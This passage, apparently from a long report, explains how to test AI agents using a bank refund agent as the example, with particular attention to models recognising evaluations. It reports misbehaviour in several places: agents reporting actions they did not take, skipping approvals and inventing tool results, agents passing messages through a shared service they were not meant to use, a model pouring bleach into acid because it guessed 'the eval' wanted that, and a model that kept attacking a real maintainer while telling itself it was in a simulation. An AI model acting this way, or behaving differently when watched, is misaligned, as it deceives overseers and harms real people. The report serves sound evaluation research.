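Only the runs in the first row can show whether an agent disregards evidence, because in the other 84 runs the agent had not checked. Agents disregarded the evidence in 30% of the first-row runs. Models varied widely in how often they checked. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and got it wrong once. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not reread it in any of its 30 runs and relied on the false report every time, so its results cannot show how it would have treated the evidence.

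The repair the bank needs to make depends on which failure occurred. An agent that does not check the account may need only a reminder, or software that rereads the account automatically after each refund. In a paired experiment, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. An agent that reads the correct balance and still reports the wrong one has a more serious problem, which a reminder will not solve.

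For each fault test, the bank should therefore record whether the fault occurred, whether the agent used the affected information, and whether the agent had by then seen anything that contradicted that information. Zhang and colleagues automated part of this by checking each faulty run for the expected trace of its fault. For instance, a run with an injected loop had to contain at least three identical calls.

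### Many agents at once

Some failures appear only when many agents share a service or deal with one another. If one agent retries a slow payment three times, it adds little load to the payment system. If 5,000 agents do so during the same slowdown, the system may receive 20,000 requests instead of 5,000. The extra requests slow it further, so more agents time out and retry. Each agent would pass if tested alone, since retrying three times is a reasonable response to a timeout.

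Agents can also influence one another's choices. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in 2025, customers' shopping agents negotiate with businesses' selling agents. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gives fast sellers an advantage over better ones. A test with only one offer cannot reveal this bias. Banks may face a similar problem if customers use agents to dispute fees and those agents learn which opening arguments get the quickest refund.

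A thousand simulated customers that are all copies of one model may make the same mistake at the same moment, even if they have different names. Real customers would use several models, and many would write their own emails, so the simulation could exaggerate a rush of identical requests and miss conflicts between different kinds of agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) instead put agents with email, a chat service and lasting memory into a live laboratory, where twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks. An exploratory study can find failures that nobody had planned for, but it cannot measure how common they are.

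Agents may find ways to interact that the testers did not provide, as OpenAI's agents did when they left one another messages in a service they were not supposed to share. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this. Testers can look for such interactions by running many agents together and checking shared storage, logs and queues for anything one agent wrote and another read.

### More combinations than anyone can test

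Suppose a refund takes eight calls to models and tools, and each call can either work or fail in one of six ways. That makes 7^8, or about 5.8 million, combinations. Testing each combination 20 times would take more than 115 million runs, even if every wrong amount counts as the same fault and the duration of faults is ignored. Varying the customer, policy and model version would multiply that number again.

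Testing one fault at a time takes 48 cases, and testing every possible pair adds 1,008. At twenty trials per case, that is about 21,000 runs, which a bank could manage for its most important task. Testing pairs is worth the effort because faults can do more harm together. In AgentChaos, combined faults lowered MapCoder's success rate by up to 86 points, compared with up to 62 points for a single type of fault injected on every call.

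The bank can shorten the list by tracing what each result depends on. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues cite an older method from distributed computing, lineage-driven fault injection, which targets the dependencies whose failure is most likely to spoil the outcome. For a refund, these include the customer's identity, the amount, the record of earlier refunds and the payment's confirmation. The bank can test slow replies from the branch-hours tool later. However, the method finds only recorded dependencies, so it would miss an undocumented one, such as a login service shared by two tools, that may make both fail together.

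## When the system recognises the test

Tests with attacks, drift and faults all assume that the agent will behave the same way with real customers. It may not if the model recognises the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The agent could then look better or worse in the sandbox than it is in production. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it has noticed the test, or badly because nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. The bank's agent might verify every customer in the sandbox and become careless in production, or it might ignore the refund limit in the sandbox because it has worked out that no real money is at stake.

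### What gives a test away

A sandbox is usually too neat. The bank's invented customers might all have names like Jane Doe, accounts opened on the same day and no messages from before the test. Maria Lopez's email states her problem clearly, and her account shows two $35 fees and little else, like an exam question that includes only the facts needed to answer it.

Exam-like requests can be a very strong cue that a system is being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 14.8% of its answers to real users' chat messages. It never appeared in AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. Tests of larger models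 may need subtler cues removed as well. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models rely mostly on format, while those approaching 12 billion parameters reason more about the situation and recognise benchmarks they have memorised.

While developing *SayDo*, a safety benchmark for models that control robots, Alt (2026) found that models often suspected a test if they met a hazard immediately, so each hazardous task in the benchmark now follows one or two ordinary tasks from the same shift. The bank could likewise put its fraudulent email after several routine requests.

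### Three separate questions

A model may recognise a test when asked, mention the test unprompted, or act differently during it. None of these implies the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first broad measurement of how well models can recognise a test when asked. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

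In September 2026, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues reported AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 newer models. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2025 because the transcripts and questions changed. Some of the new questions were indirect, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone. A set of questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another, so the team chose up to five questions for each model.

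They also found that about 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts depended on which model had written them. If the bank compares a new model's sandbox transcripts with an older model's live ones, it may partly be measuring the difference between the two models.

Asking a model whether it is being tested gives a rough upper limit on its awareness, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has established.

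To measure unprompted awareness, testers have a grading model search the transcript and any written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found such remarks in 36.3% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 17.1% with an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, when both models reasoned before acting. These figures include passing doubts, after which the models often carried on as if the situation were real. Even so, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested, according to a report cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026).

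### Why silence proves little

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it only in reasoning that the testers cannot read. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in the UK AI Security Institute's study, but the Institute had no access to its reasoning.

In work by the Institute that Donnelly and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests when asked after an interaction, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who counted only those would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

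Researchers have looked inside models for signs that they recognise a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal that separated test prompts from real ones in six open models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the signal's strength on a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The models may have recognised tests without mentioning them, or the signal may be a poor measure of recognition.

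To settle such questions, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark its answers with a § symbol when it had recognised an evaluation, and to leave that awareness out of its reasoning. None of the three kinds of interpretability method they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues to recognise evaluations.

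### Separating the task from its surroundings

If an agent recognises a test, the bank needs to know whether the request or the fake bank revealed it. In April 2026, Souly and colleagues published a design that separates these causes. It builds on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model tests another by playing the user and writing the tools' replies. Without guidance, the simulating model sometimes invents suspiciously convenient tools or gives obviously fake replies. The Institute therefore inspected the requests sent by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and copied its tools and prompts.

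| Task | Surroundings | Source of the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding work | Real | The Institute's own staff using Claude Code |
| The same work | Simulated | A language model summarises each real task, and the test software runs it again |
| Safety research that the model could sabotage | Simulated | Scenarios written for the test |

A model that can distinguish real coding work from the simulated rerun is identifying the test by its surroundings, while one that recognises only the sabotage scenarios is identifying it by the task.

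When the models saw a real transcript and a rerun side by side, most did worse than chance at picking the test, and the best was right 62% of the time. They recognised the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often because the situation was so sensitive and the stakes high. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that open models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was.

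Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task need not invalidate a test, because the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. An email with a hidden payment instruction may look like a test wherever it arrives. But this argument holds only if the test has the same mix of tasks as real use. If the bank sends its agent 500 fraudulent emails in a row, the agent gets a clue that it is being tested, one it would never get from a live inbox.

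### Using the real software

Even a careful copy of an agent's software can differ from the original. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system, DISH, that avoids this by running the model inside the real Claude Code or a similar coding program from OpenAI or Google. The model gets the program's real instructions and tool definitions, while a simulator controls what the user writes and what the tools return.

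They also spent more computation on the simulator's replies:

1. The simulator drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the model under test points out what looks artificial.
3. The simulator revises the draft.
4. The copy chooses the version that looks more like real use.

In the main experiments, the simulator made four drafts of every reply and put each through two rounds of criticism. The copy then chose one of the four results by comparing them in a knockout.

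Realism was measured by showing the model under test one test transcript and one real transcript and asking which was more realistic. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the model chose the test transcript. A result of 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart.

| Model | General tests, standard | General tests, more computation | Coding tests, standard | Coding tests, real software |
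|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both techniques helped, and combining them gave the best result for every model in the coding tests. However, the gains from the real software were statistically clear only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and every model could still usually identify the test. Unusual tasks don't fully explain this, because when Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated the Institute's comparison with 50 real coding tasks, neither technique alone raised the simulated version's share to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. So the near-chance results from April do not hold for these newer models and this simulator.

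The results looked much better when judged by unprompted mentions of the test. Adding the extra computation to the real software cut Claude Opus 4.7's score for stated awareness from 0.31 to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. A team that looked only at this score would think it had solved the problem.

Making the tests more realistic also changed their content. Harmful requests became less blatant and developed more gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with them more often. In long tasks, Opus 4.8 sometimes reported actions it had not taken or skipped required approvals. GPT-5.5 behaved better, partly because the realistic tests no longer contained the situations that had provoked its most drastic actions. Because the models were responding to different events, these results do not isolate the effect of test awareness. But the bank can conclude that a short, obvious test could miss an agent that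 skips approvals.

The tests also strayed further from their intended scenarios, especially when GPT-5.5 supplied the criticism. A model that helps write its own test could in principle make it easier, though the researchers saw no sign of this. Replaying past conversations, as OpenAI does, is another way to bring a model's awareness of being tested closer to its level in production.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

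Alt's *SayDo*, published in November 2026, gives six models harmless-sounding instructions in dangerous situations. In one task, a model is told to mix a laboratory solution from two bottles that turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Each of the 11 tasks comes in six settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models were also safer when they showed suspicion. If this holds generally, simulations make robots look safer than they are. But Alt concludes that awareness did not systematically influence the outcomes. In one episode with the bleach and acid, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct. It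 then guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

The difference between 24% and 39% could arise even if awareness had no effect. Across the models with visible reasoning, signs of awareness appeared in 19% of episodes that required a single answer but only 6% of those with step-by-step control. Most of them came from DeepSeek, whose unsafe rate also rose from 2% in chat to 80% in the robot simulator. Here is an invented example in which awareness makes no difference within either setting:

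| Setting | Unsafe, with signs of awareness | Unsafe, without |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Robot | 6 of 10 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Both together | 10 of 50 (20%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |

Episodes in which the model recognises the test look twice as safe only because most of them are chats. Even within one setting, an obvious hazard could make a model both more likely to suspect a test and more likely to refuse, so that awareness wrongly appears to cause the refusal. To find out what awareness causes, researchers have to add or remove it while keeping the task the same.

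The simplest way to make a model aware of a test is to tell it. *Value Leakage* (2026) put a note before each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The models' stated awareness of being tested rose, and their values biased their answers much less. The note may have worked partly as a hint to be careful, so the result does not show what happens when a model becomes suspicious without being told.

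Other researchers have edited models' written reasoning, with mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who added or removed thoughts about being tested and found that this changed how often models acted covertly. They also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

Changing a model's internal activity has had clearer effects. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) shifted this activity towards or away from test awareness and found significant changes in safety behaviour, which differed between models. But the same shift might also affect refusal directly, not only through test awareness.

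In November 2026, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues examined that possibility in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They looked for neurons, the individual units of the network, whose activity changed when a model wrote about being tested. Holding 5,000 of these at their usual level almost eliminated such remarks. In QwQ-32B, it also reduced refusals of harmful requests, even in runs where the model would not have mentioned a test.

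The missing remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half came from losing the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. When the researchers preserved that contribution but still suppressed the remarks, refusals partly recovered. The rest may reflect unstated awareness or some other side effect. This helps to reconcile the earlier results, at least for this model, because deleting a sentence about a test changes little, but altering the neurons behind it also weakens the tendency to refuse.

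### Rebuilding the July incident

In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a simulated reconstruction of its July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The model described the people it targeted as "personas" in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined whether this belief explained the attack.

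The researchers took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 would have relied on just before submitting the code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 then continued the task with a simulator that had no internet access and based its replies on the original records. Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When asked separately, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person.

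The researchers also built 100 new scenarios, in which eight models worked on simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

In more than half of their runs, most models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. Its 32% rate may therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the rebuilt incident.

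The zero for Opus 5.5 has the opposite problem, because recent Claude models suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test. The result for Mythos 5 is more reliable because the model seldom voiced suspicion during the task and had already attacked real people in July. When asked afterwards, however, it identified the purpose of the test 45% of the time.

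The reconstruction also suggests that what a model is doing can lead it to believe it is in a simulation. The longer Mythos 5 continued its attack, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. A grading model judged that the new evidence counted against this belief in 18 of 25 runs and supported it in only one. Mythos 5 gave weak reasons, such as the project containing a file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of completing the task.

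They therefore recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Models sometimes say this in real use too. OpenAI found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic. If the bank's agent sends an improper refund because Maria Lopez "is obviously a test customer", the bank should count the run as a failure. A real customer with a new account and a tidy email could look just as artificial.

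## Basing tests on production traffic without exposing it

Tests built from messages customers have already sent would have a realistic mix of requests and would be harder for a model to recognise as tests, but a sandbox is supposed to keep those messages out. Microsoft's ProxyDrift replaces each message with a set of labels and builds artificial requests from the label totals. OpenAI's deployment simulation keeps the conversations, removes identifying details and has an unreleased model write the next reply.

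### Labels instead of messages

ProxyDrift monitors an assistant in a suite of office software with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules stop the developers from reading what users ask, what the assistant answers or which documents it works on, so they can't simply look at whether their tests resemble real use. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe these steps:

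1. After each session, a language model inside the protected production environment reads the request and assigns 17 labels, such as what the user wants, the subject, the tone and the urgency. Ordinary software measures four more: the length in characters, the length in words, the language and the types of file attached.
2. The 21 labels leave the protected environment, and the text stays inside.
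3. Every day, software counts how often each value of a label occurs and how often each pair of values occurs together.
4. It compares these totals with the totals for the test set.
5. A probability model draws new sets of labels from the totals, and a language model writes a request to fit each set.

Every label takes its value from a fixed list, with 25 options for the user's intention and five for urgency. If the model returns a value that is not on the list, a program prompts it again with a description of the error, up to ten times. In a version for the bank, Maria Lopez's email might become "fee refund, frustrated, informal, medium urgency, English, 40 to 100 words, no attachment", which leaves out her name and the $35.

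### A score corrected for chance

To compare production with the test set, ProxyDrift uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which came to 0.33 for the bank's mix of requests. Levit and colleagues consider such a number hard to interpret alone, so they compare it with the distance that chance would give. Their alignment score is

a = max(0, 1 − d / s)

where d is the distance between production and the test, and s is the average distance after randomly shuffling the test's shares among the types of request. A score of 1 means that the two mixes are identical. A score of 0 means that the test is no closer to production than a random shuffle.

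The bank's real requests were 60% fee refunds, 30% lost cards and 10% disputed payments, while its test had 30%, 30% and 40%. These shares can be arranged in only three different ways:

| Fee refund | Lost card | Disputed payment | Distance from production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% (the actual test) | 0.326 |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.282 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.229 |

The average distance over the six possible arrangements is 0.279, and 1 − 0.326 / 0.279 is about −0.17, which is negative, so the alignment is 0. The bank has given the largest share of its test to its rarest request, which is the worst arrangement of those three numbers. If it changed the test to 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance would fall to 0.125 and the average would be 0.296, so the alignment would rise to 0.58. Levit and colleagues call an alignment below one third bad and one of at least two thirds good. A label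 with 25 values has too many arrangements to list, so they use 50,000 random shuffles.

With this correction, a test with equal numbers of each type gets an alignment of 0, because shuffling changes nothing and d equals s. This happens even when the test is nearly perfect, for example if production is split 34%, 33% and 33%. The bank should therefore look at the distance as well as the score.

ProxyDrift takes a weighted average of the scores for all the labels. Experts choose the weights, because a change in what users want matters more than a change in how formally they write. ProxyDrift also reduces the weight of labels that repeat each other. For example, if knowing the word count removes 90% of the uncertainty about the character count, the character count keeps 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%, of its weight.

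### Drawing new requests from the totals

Drawing each label separately from its daily totals is the easiest way to create a new set of labels, but it produces combinations no real user would send, such as a request for a legal document in a casual tone. Suppose 30% of the bank's email is about lost cards, and 80% of those messages are urgent, compared with 10% of the rest. Urgent messages are then 31% of all email, and separate draws would make 31% of fee complaints urgent, about three times the true share.

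ProxyDrift avoids much of this with a Chow-Liu tree, a method from 1968. Software calculates the mutual information between every pair of labels, which is how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other. It then keeps the 20 links that connect all 21 labels with the highest total mutual information and no loops. To create a request, it draws a value for one central label from the overall totals, then draws values for the labels linked to it based on that value, and continues outwards. The bank's version might draw "lost card" first and then make the message urgent with a probability of 80%.

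Rare values need extra care. If only three people asked about foreign cheques and all three were angry, that may be a coincidence. ProxyDrift therefore mixes the observed shares with the overall ones:

share used = (1 − γ) × observed share + γ × overall share

Here γ is the square root of the p-value from a statistical test of whether the two differ. A p-value of 0.01, which is strong evidence of a difference, gives a γ of 0.1, so the observed shares count for 90%. With a p-value of 0.49, they count for only 30%. If there are too few records for the test, as with the three angry customers, ProxyDrift uses only the overall shares.

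This keeps flukes out of the test set, but it also blurs real patterns in rare requests. The tree loses detail too, because it directly represents only 20 of the 210 pairs of labels. A fraud that stands out only by an unusual combination of three labels would probably disappear.

### What the matched test set revealed

Levit and colleagues tried this on requests to create Excel files, using production totals from one week in April 2026. Microsoft's existing test set, which people had built over the product's lifetime to cover its functions, scored 0.284 on alignment. About 1,000 sets of labels from the tree scored 0.917, and the same number from separate draws scored 0.897.

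The important result is the hand-made set's low score. Both samplers took their shares from production, so they were bound to score well. The tree's extra 0.02 may just be variation between samples, and it is poor evidence that the tree preserves combinations of labels, because the alignment score measures each label separately.

A grading model that scored the assistant's work from 1 to 5 gave it lower averages on the matched test set than on the hand-made one. Accuracy fell from 4.29 to 3.71, and reliability from 3.85 to 3.44. Levit and colleagues conclude that the hand-made set had inflated the scores. That is plausible, since people who write tests to cover a list of functions may well write clearer requests than users do. But the matched requests were also artificial, and some may have been hard because their labels fitted together badly. Comparing these results with scores from real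 sessions would show which set measures the assistant's quality more accurately.

The synthetic requests also have to match their labels. To check this, the researchers wrote three requests from each of 450 sets of labels, labelled the requests again and measured the difference between the old and new labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference fell from 0.282 to 0.158 after they merged values that the model confused, split some that were too broad and rewrote the definitions. Common emotions usually kept their labels, but rarer ones such as curiosity and uncertainty were often relabelled "neutral". A bank would need to watch for this because unsure customers are harder to serve than calm ones.

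To test naturalness, the researchers had another language model classify 100 real and 100 synthetic requests as human or synthetic. It was right 54% of the time, which is no better than chance for a sample of that size. This is weaker evidence of naturalness than it seems, because the model labelled almost everything human, correctly identifying 92% of the real requests but only 16% of the synthetic ones. When the researchers gave it signs to look for, such as overly polished grammar, it identified 39% of the synthetic requests and its overall accuracy rose to 65%.

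The labels can also help locate problems. Users whose requests showed frustration gave a thumbs-down 93% of the time. Among questions about existing Excel files, those that depended on formulas or filters had somewhat more thumbs-down ratings than average. This led the developers to discover that their software was dropping this information before the model saw it. Restoring it fixed three of five sampled failures with formulas and two of five with filters. These samples are tiny, but the fault was real and easy to understand once the developers knew where to look.

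### Is removing the text enough?

The fixed lists protect users because a model that can choose only listed values cannot pass on Maria's account number, even if a hostile email tells it to. The model that writes the synthetic requests never sees a real one, so it can't repeat a customer's sentences, as a generator trained on real requests might.

But a set of 21 labels can itself be distinctive. The 14 labels that take a single value allow about 20 billion combinations. Many are impossible or absurd, such as a request with over 100 words and under 50 characters, but enough remain for a set to be unique. Suppose a colleague knows that Maria wrote in Portuguese last Tuesday, attached a PDF and asked about a medical matter. If only one set fits, the colleague also learns that she was frustrated and her request was urgent. The colleague would need access to the individual sets, which Microsoft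 stores before adding them up. The bank should therefore restrict that access and delete the sets once it has the totals.

The totals reveal less, but they are not differentially private. If yesterday's table has one request in Hindi about a legal matter, the count would have been zero without that user. Anyone who knows about the other requests can tell with certainty whether the user was included, and differential privacy doesn't allow that at any useful value of ε. Levit and colleagues don't describe adding noise or requiring a minimum count before publishing a total.

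The bank could add a formal privacy guarantee, but its totals would become less accurate. If every label has a single value, one email adds 1 to one cell in each of the 210 tables of pairs. A standard way to protect that email at ε = 1 is to add random noise with an average size of about 210 to every cell. This would barely change a count of 50,000 emails but would obscure a count of 40. Other methods add less noise, but more is needed to protect a customer who writes often, or if the bank publishes new totals every day.

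Levit and colleagues name Aug-PE, the version of Private Evolution for text, as the closest relative of their system. Aug-PE does provide differential privacy. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) compares Aug-PE with a newer method and measures how well the synthetic text works under different privacy budgets, so a user can see how much usefulness is lost at each level of protection. ProxyDrift has no privacy budget to adjust. Its protection comes from coarse labels and control over who sees them, which may be adequate inside one company but is harder to justify for data that the bank gives to an outside contractor.

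### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Labels also discard whatever their authors did not think to describe, and a model may misbehave because of exactly such a detail. Deployment simulation keeps the details by using the conversations themselves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. **Sample.** Researchers choose past conversations at random and cut each one off after a message from the user. They keep everything before that point, including the old model's replies.
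2. **Generate.** The new model writes the next reply in an environment as close to production as possible.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. **Forecast.** For each known kind, the researchers fix the instructions to a grading model and count how often it finds that behaviour. The rate is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

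Suppose the bank replays 20,000 past conversations with a new version of its agent, and in 24 of them the agent falsely claims to have made a refund. The forecast rate is 0.12%, or 120 per 100,000 replies. A benchmark of difficult cases can show which of two versions handles them better, but it cannot forecast this rate, because nobody knows how often customers present cases that difficult.

OpenAI researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information automatically. They tracked 20 behaviours, of which 11 were kinds of harmful content and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

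### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

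Three of the six errors with the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models had given an unsafe answer to those prompts, so they could not be used to predict any change. This is a weakness of a test that has become too easy for the models, but a better set of prompts might have narrowed the gap. Across all 27 cases, including those where the rate barely changed, the score was 20 to 16.

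Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, which means predicting 15 or 6.7 when the truth is 10. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
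| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row would be very useful to a bank, since it predicts a threefold rise in a behaviour that could lead an agent to report imaginary refunds. But in the last three rows, assuming no change gives a better forecast.

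Overall, deployment simulation did no better than that assumption. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast p and K cases in N replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. The simulation beat the previous rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). The average depends heavily on two common behaviours. Leaving out the false statements in the fourth row would make the simulation look better than the previous rate, while leaving out the tool results in the first would make it look much worse. So the comparison is too fragile to settle which method is better in general.

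For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change on 8 of 11. Williams and colleagues emphasise these behaviours because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. However, nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on the ones that do. A bank could start from the old rate and investigate any behaviour where the simulation gives a very different figure.

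The researchers registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation after release and registered new ones before looking at the results. They later found they had recorded the old rate for the false statements as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their method. They also corrected a mistake that had made the forecasts from challenging prompts look worse than they were. After the corrections, deployment simulation still beat those forecasts on 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they made the changes after seeing the results.

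### Why one forecast was wrong by 21 times

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in its browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. This may have been because users sent GPT-5.4 different requests from those they sent GPT-5.2, or because the simulation ran the model differently from the live service.

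Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The requests and the model then matched production, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the large errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the software they used to run the model differed from the software for live traffic, and they have since fixed this mismatch.

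That is encouraging, since a company can repair its software more easily than it can predict its users. It also means the company should check the simulation before trusting it. The bank could replay last month's conversations in the simulation with its current agent and see whether the error rates match the known ones.

Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit in the third step can find something new. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release detected it. The audit found nothing new for GPT-5.4, and neither did an audit of about 700,000 real conversations. The researchers infer from this that no new misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, but they assume that their audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. One detection of a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for that assumption.

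### Does the model recognise a replay?

A replayed conversation begins with a real person's messages, so it has few of the cues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as real use or a test. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test. It also called 5.38% of real conversations tests, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. For simulated conversations, the figure was 5.1%, according to OpenAI.

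Remarks in the model's reasoning followed the same pattern. In 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2's reasoning included remarks about whether someone was testing its alignment, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. The rate in the simulation was within 2.6 times the production rate.

This comparison used the easiest case for the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model would continue an older model's conversations, and could detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The traditional tests were also easy to recognize as tests, because they included exam questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

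### Replaying work that needs tools

The bank's agent looks up accounts as well as writing replies. If a new version requests an account that the old version never looked up, the log has no response to replay, and the test must not use the live accounts.

Williams and colleagues studied this problem with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 did the work, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with four kinds of help:

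- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including a temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of earlier tool calls and their results
- access to network services that allowed reading but no changes

A judging model then saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, so it could no longer tell the two apart. Each kind of help also improved the result on its own.

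Simulated results can look real and still be wrong, as the experiments with simulated databases showed. OpenAI's simulator had the advantage of running many commands on real code. The bank could do the equivalent by rebuilding each customer's account as it was when the email arrived and letting a stateful mock handle the refund.

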